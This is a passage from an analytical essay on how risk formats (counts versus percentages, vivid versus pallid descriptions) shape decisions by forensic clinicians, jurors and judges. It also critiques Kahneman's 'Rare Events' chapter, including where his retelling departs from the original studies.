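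In *Communicating Violence Risk Information to Forensic Decisionmakers*, Hilton, Harris and colleagues (2005) judged decisions by whether they placed higher-risk patients under greater security than lower-risk ones. Sixty experienced forensic clinicians each read about one patient of relatively high risk and one of relatively low risk. The clinicians distinguished the two best when they had a summary statement of the probability of violence. Without that information, they tended to be conservative or even declined to decide. This is evidence for giving clinicians a probability, but not for expressing it as a percentage rather than a count.

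Their standard suggests a fair way to compare the formats. A format that makes every patient seem more dangerous leads to more detention, but it improves decisions only if it helps clinicians tell dangerous patients from safe ones. The Mr. Jones result covers only one level of risk, 20%, so it can't show whether either format does that.

### Vivid descriptions and forensic facilities

If counts frighten people by giving them something to picture, a more graphic description of the violence should frighten them too. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Communicating violence risk*, a survey of 226 experienced clinical psychologists with a professional interest in forensic work. They varied the format of the risk ("20 out of 100 patients" or "20% likely") and whether the description of the violence was vivid or pallid.

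The frequency format and the vivid description each led to more conservative decisions, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. Finding both effects in the same group is consistent with a common cause but doesn't prove one, since people who are generally more responsive to wording would also show both. The imagery account also implies that the format should matter less when the description is vivid, because the reader already has a picture. Two separate effects don't show whether that is true.

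The restriction to forensic facilities is harder to interpret. Clinicians who work in them may have met more violent patients, so a description may bring more memories to mind. But they don't seem to see more danger in general. In her reanalysis of the 1997 survey, Harris found no overall difference between these clinicians and others in the estimated probability of harm, although differences appeared in some smaller subgroups.

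The pattern could also be due to chance. The 226 people were divided among two formats, two kinds of description and two kinds of workplace, which leaves an average of only 28 per combination, and differences between groups that small often fail to replicate. The archived surveys from the 1990s also recorded whether respondents worked full-time in a forensic facility, so researchers could look for the same pattern in that data. If the pattern is real, the wording of a risk estimate may matter less to clinicians outside such facilities than the 41% and 21% suggest.

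### Former jurors and judges

Clinicians often give their estimates to people with no clinical training. Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?*, had 103 former jurors read expert testimony that presented a defendant's risk as numbers, as a category or as a plan for managing it. The expert estimated a 17% chance of reoffending within 7 years and 31% within 10. The jurors' own estimates averaged from about 40% to 62%, and those who read the numbers gave the lowest ratings of risk. A second experiment with 199 people, mostly undergraduates, tried ways of making the numbers easier to use, but participants still overestimated the risk, though somewhat less.

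*Communicating violence risk during testimony* (Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues, 2019) reported a similar study with a larger group of 155 former jurors. Their predictions of violence were highest when the testimony gave only a category, such as "medium risk", or only the treatment the defendant needed. Adding visual aids or examples of base rates to the numbers made no difference, and no format changed the jurors' decisions about sentencing and release. Similarly, in Slovic and Monahan's 1995 study, the answer scale halved clinicians' estimates but did not change their views on coercion.

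Both juror studies mainly compare numbers with words, so they are only indirect evidence about counts and percentages. *Communicating violence risk: judicial decision making in involuntary civil commitments* compares the two directly. In it, 403 judges each read one of ten vignettes, which presented a risk in one of five ways and at one of two levels. Judges gave more restrictive rulings when they read a prediction of violence than when they read a description of the patient's risk or a plan for managing it. But the form of the prediction (category, probability or frequency) made no difference to how restrictive the rulings were.

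If the vignettes were evenly distributed, about 80 judges saw each format. That is enough for a good chance of detecting a gap as wide as the one between 41% and 21%, but not a much smaller one. Only 18.28% of the judges approached took part, a lower rate than in any of the three clinician surveys. Judges also have a legal standard to apply and are used to hearing experts, so their rulings can't show that clinicians would be equally unaffected.

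## Kahneman's explanation, and how his retelling differs from the studies

In chapter 30 of *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, "Rare Events", Kahneman uses the cancer ratings and the discharge decisions as part of an argument about why people overreact to some unlikely events and ignore others. The chapter begins with his own behaviour in Israel during a period of suicide bombings on buses. In under three years, 23 bombings killed 236 people, while about 1.3 million people rode the buses each day. Kahneman knew the danger to him was negligible, but he disliked stopping next to a bus at a red light and drove off faster than usual when the light changed.

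Kahneman explains this with two kinds of thinking, which resemble Epstein's experiential and rational modes. *System 1* is fast and automatic, and *System 2* is slow and effortful. A person may know through System 2 that a bomb is unlikely, but this knowledge can't switch off the picture and fear that System 1 produces.

### Estimates and decision weights

People may *overestimate* the probability of an unlikely event, or they may *overweight* the event, letting it influence a choice more than its probability warrants. When people are asked how likely a third-party candidate is to become the next US president, they only have to estimate a probability. When they are asked what they would pay for a bet that wins $1,000 if it happens, their answer also depends on how much weight they give that outcome.

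Kahneman cites a study by the psychologist Craig Fox, who asked basketball fans to estimate each of the eight NBA playoff teams' chances of winning. Their estimates added up to 240%, although only one team could win. Fox also asked how much cash a bet on each team was worth to them if it paid $160 for a win, and the answers added up to $287. Kahneman takes these results as evidence of both mistakes. But by the fans' own estimates, the eight bets were worth $384 together, more than the fans said. Overestimation alone could explain why their answers added up to more than $160.

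The distinction is also hard to apply to the two risk studies. Clinicians who read that a patient's risk is 20% have little left to estimate, so a difference in their decisions should come mainly from how much weight they give that risk. Yamagishi's participants were also given the probability, but they responded with a rating from 0 to 25, which is neither an estimate of probability nor a decision. Kahneman doesn't say whether the ratings reflect overestimating the probability or giving it too much weight.

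A *decision weight* is how much an outcome's probability counts in a choice. The idea comes from prospect theory, an account of risky choice that Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1979. They later estimated from people's choices between gambles with modest stakes that a 10% chance has a weight of 18.6 out of 100 and a 90% chance has a weight of 71.2. The second chance is nine times as large as the first, but its weight is only 3.8 times as large. People give small chances too much weight, which Kahneman calls the *possibility effect*, and near-certainties too little, which he calls the *certainty effect*.

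In prospect theory, the weight people give an outcome depends only on its probability. A 10% chance should therefore count the same whether the prize is money or roses, and whether the text says "10%" or "10 of every 100". Kahneman drops this assumption, first allowing the weight to depend on the prize and then on the wording as well.

### Emotion, money or vividness

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that people respond less to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. They asked how much people would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of something unpleasant. Heard and Rakow (2022), in *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*, give the median answers:

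| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A short, painful but harmless electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid the higher chance of losing money, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the higher chance of a shock. In another experiment, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The kiss was preferred by 35% of those who were certain to receive whichever they chose, and by 70% of those who had only a 1% chance of receiving it.

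Kahneman contrasts this paper with *Valuing Money and Things* (McGraw, Shafir and Todorov, 2010), which he credits to a team from Princeton, although McGraw was at the University of Colorado. McGraw and his colleagues thought the important difference was between money and everything else. People can combine an 84% chance and $59 into a value of roughly $50, but they can't easily do the same with an 84% chance of a dozen roses.

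As Kahneman describes it, the team tested the role of emotion by asking people what they would pay to avoid a 21% or an 84% chance of having to paint an apartment or clean dormitory toilets after a weekend's use. Cleaning the toilets should arouse more emotion, but the decision weights for the two chores were the same, so Kahneman concludes that the strength of the emotion can't be the explanation. He says the team "challenged" the earlier paper, whereas *Valuing Money and Things* says in its abstract that it is "generalizing on" that paper. This is a milder description, but the result for the chores still counts against the emotional explanation.

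Another of the team's results surprised Kahneman. People still responded weakly to the probability when the description of the roses included their price, $59, even though they could have used it to calculate a value as they did for cash. His explanation is that a rich, vivid picture of an outcome reduces the role of probability, whether or not the outcome is emotional. Someone who imagines the roses sees the same bouquet whether the chance of receiving it is 21% or 84%. Another possible explanation is that a person who would never spend $59 on flowers has no reason to use that price as a starting point for calculating their value.

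Kahneman proposes testing his prediction that people will respond less to the difference between a 21% and an 84% chance if the prize is a large blue cardboard envelope containing $59 than if it is simply $59. The envelope gives them something to picture without adding much emotion or changing the amount of money, so the experiment could separate vividness from both other explanations. Kahneman expresses "reasonably high confidence" in the prediction but offers no data, and nobody seems to have published a test of it.

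Later research on the wider dispute is mixed. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the choice between the kiss and $50 with 7,218 people. When the outcome was certain, 51% chose the kiss, and when its chance was 1%, 47% did. This small difference is in the opposite direction to the one all three explanations predict. A kiss is emotional, easy to picture and not money, so each explanation implies that it should become more attractive relative to $50 when its chance is small. The project did not repeat the experiment with shocks, and FORRT's atlas of replications lists no other attempt to replicate the original paper.

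Heard and Rakow did find a weaker response to probability for a more emotional risk. They showed 85 students identical graphs of relative risk, labelled as either lung cancer from smoking or car crashes from speeding. Between the low and high risk levels, the students' sense of risk rose less for cancer, which people in a separate study had dreaded more. A car crash is at least as easy to picture as lung cancer, so this result fits an explanation based on emotion better than one based on vividness. But the cancer ratings started higher, so they had less room to rise, and the students already had beliefs about both dangers. In a second study, with 100 people, the difference between the two risks was larger when people read a single written statement than when they saw a graph.

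### Making the probability vivid

Kahneman next applies vividness to the way a probability is written. He asks readers to consider a vaccine with "a 0.001% risk of permanent disability", which seems small. He then restates the risk as one disabled child among 100,000 vaccinated children. Readers now picture that child, and the healthy children fade into the background. In Kahneman's account, System 1 handles individuals much better than categories, so the same probability gets a larger decision weight when it is written as a count. With the urns, he likewise sees the winning marbles clearly against a vague white background, and eight of them make him more hopeful than one.

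Bonner and Newell cite research in which people found rare events, such as a vaccine's side effects, easier to imagine when the risk was given as a frequency than as a probability. This is some evidence for Kahneman's claim that counts make events easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that people give the events more weight because they are easier to imagine.

Kahneman's explanation works best for very small risks like the vaccine's. He notes that people sometimes ignore chances below 1% altogether, but give them too much weight once they pay attention, so vivid wording could turn no concern into a great deal. The clinicians were unlikely to overlook a 20% risk of violence in either format, and death rates of 12.86% and 24.14% are not small either. Readers could also have found the vaccine's risk more alarming as a count without picturing anyone, because 1 is much larger than 0.001 and they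 may have paid too little attention to the 100,000.

Likely events would be a useful test, because Kahneman expects vividness to strengthen the certainty effect too. He argues that when something is likely, people think about the exception. For example, people asked how likely a newborn is to leave hospital within three days think of medical problems. If the chance of winning is 90%, ten losing marbles in an urn of 100 should therefore stand out more than one in an urn of 10, and the larger urn should look worse. Reyna's account implies the reverse, while Epstein's implies the same result as Kahneman's for a different reason.

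By the same reasoning, "90 of every 100 patients" should seem less alarming than "a 90% chance", because the ten harmless patients stand out. The cancer comparison and the 20% discharge case involve risks too low to test this prediction.

Kahneman also warns that people can choose a format to manipulate others. His example comes from Slovic and his colleagues, who quote a statement by advocates for mental health services that seriously mentally ill people who were not taking their medication commit about 1,000 homicides a year in the United States. The same risk could be stated as 1,000 deaths among 273 million Americans, or as an annual chance of about 0.00036%. Slovic notes that the advocates openly wanted to frighten the public into supporting more funding. But the example doesn't show readers neglecting a denominator, because the advocates' statement didn't include one.

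His other example is DNA evidence in court. He says a defence lawyer should tell jurors that a false match occurs "in 1 of 1,000 capital cases", because they will then imagine the defendant being wrongly convicted, while a prosecutor should prefer to say that the chance of a false match is 0.1%. The two statements may also differ in meaning. If 0.1% is the chance that the DNA of someone who didn't leave the sample would match it, false matches should occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, because some defendants did leave it. The defence lawyer's version would then overstate the risk as well as make it more vivid.

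### When people learn from experience

Kahneman limits his claim about overweighting to events that people read about or have on their minds. When they learn the odds from experience, they often give rare events too little weight.

In a typical experiment, people choose between two buttons. One might pay $10 on 5% of presses and the other $1 on 50%, so both pay an average of 50 cents a press. People who read these odds tend to overweight the rare $10. Others learn the odds by pressing the buttons many times before making the choice that counts. According to Kahneman, researchers never find overweighting in this second group and often find underweighting.

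One reason is that many people never encounter the rare event. Someone who presses the 5% button 20 times has about a 36% chance of never seeing it pay. Kahneman's examples are Californians, most of whom have never felt a big earthquake, and bankers in 2007, none of whom had lived through a ruinous financial crisis. But unlucky sampling can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between description and experience remains when people draw large samples (Kellen et al., 2016).

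Kahneman suggests that people combine their experiences into a general impression. He imagines two colleagues who could help with a problem. Adele is reliably helpful, while Brian is usually a little less helpful but sometimes extremely generous. If people treated the choice as a gamble with stated odds, they would overweight Brian's rare generosity. He thinks that in practice they go to Adele because their overall impression of her is better.

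Clinicians learn about the risk of violence both from written estimates and from their own patients. Those who judged Mr. Jones read an expert's estimate, and Kahneman expects people to overweight a risk presented that way. But clinicians who have discharged many patients without hearing of any violence may give the risk too little weight in their everyday decisions. The experiment therefore can't show that clinicians are too cautious at work.

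### Where the book departs from its sources

Kahneman's notes cite both original papers, but several details in the chapter don't match the research.

| Detail | In the book | In the research, or by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Jones's risk when 41% and 21% refused discharge | 10% | 20% |
| Death rate compared with "1,286 out of 10,000" | "24.14% of the population" in one result and "24.4 out of 100" in another | 24.14 out of 100 |
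| People who judged the death rates | Different people for each version | The same people for every version |
| Cause of death | An unnamed disease | Cancer |
| Unharmed children for each child disabled by the vaccine | 999,999 | 99,999 |

The percentage in the second row matters most. Kahneman introduces Yamagishi's result as evidence that the frequency format has a large effect. But both of Yamagishi's cancer statements gave counts, so comparing them can't show what happens when a count replaces a percentage. Readers of the book may think two studies found that counts have more effect than percentages or chances, but only the discharge study tested this. Kahneman's conclusion may still be right, since people in the COVID-19 experiments also rated a risk as higher when it was given as a count rather than a percentage.

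The wording "24.14% of the population" appears in *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings*, a 2004 article by Slovic and three colleagues that Kahneman cites in the notes to an earlier chapter. He may have taken one description from that article and another from Yamagishi's paper and treated them as separate findings. The figure of 24.4 looks like a copying error.

A similar mix-up probably explains why Kahneman gives the risk of violence as 10%. Slovic and his colleagues tested wordings for both 10% and 20%, and Kahneman quotes the 10% wordings with the results for the 20% ones. This doesn't affect his psychological argument, because both groups were still given the same risk. But it makes the clinicians seem more cautious than they were. Refusing discharge at a 10% risk would detain nine harmless patients for every violent one, compared with four at a 20% risk.

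Describing separate groups also makes the cancer result seem weaker than it was, because only people who rated both versions could contradict themselves.

The error about the vaccinated children concerns the denominator but is harmless. With 999,999 unharmed children, the risk would be one in a million, a tenth of the risk Kahneman had just given. Think Insights' *Denominator Neglect*, a consultancy's web page, quotes the same number, so the mistake isn't confined to one copy of the book.

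### Whether direct comparison removes the effect

Kahneman says the cancer effect would "surely be reduced or eliminated" if people compared the two statements directly, because they would then use System 2. He adds that in ordinary life people usually see only one version of a risk and don't think of the other. He cites no experiment for his prediction, but elsewhere in the book he discusses a general reason to expect it. Christopher Hsee, one of the researchers behind the kisses and shocks, found that some features are hard to judge until people see two options together. The size of a denominator could be one of them.

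Yamagishi's experiment can't settle the question, because participants rated the two statements in separate questionnaires.

The urn experiments are a better test of the claim that comparison eliminates the effect, and they count against it. People see both urns before choosing, yet by Kahneman's figure, 30% to 40% choose the one with the worse odds. Some of those choices are ordinary mistakes, but Dale and colleagues still found a bias towards the large urn when their design accounted for such mistakes.

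Comparison might still reduce the effect. Testing this would require showing the same statements separately to one group and side by side to another. The result could also depend on the question. Comparing the bowls let some of Epstein's players see which had the better odds, but they chose the other anyway. Yamagishi asked only for a judgment of risk. If people saw 1,286 of 10,000 beside 24.14 of 100, many more might correctly say which death rate was higher.

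Comparing the two formats directly would probably remove the clinicians' inconsistency, because "20 of every 100" and "a 20% chance" are easy to recognise as the same risk. But the clinicians would still have to decide whether a 20% risk of violence justified keeping Mr. Jones in hospital.
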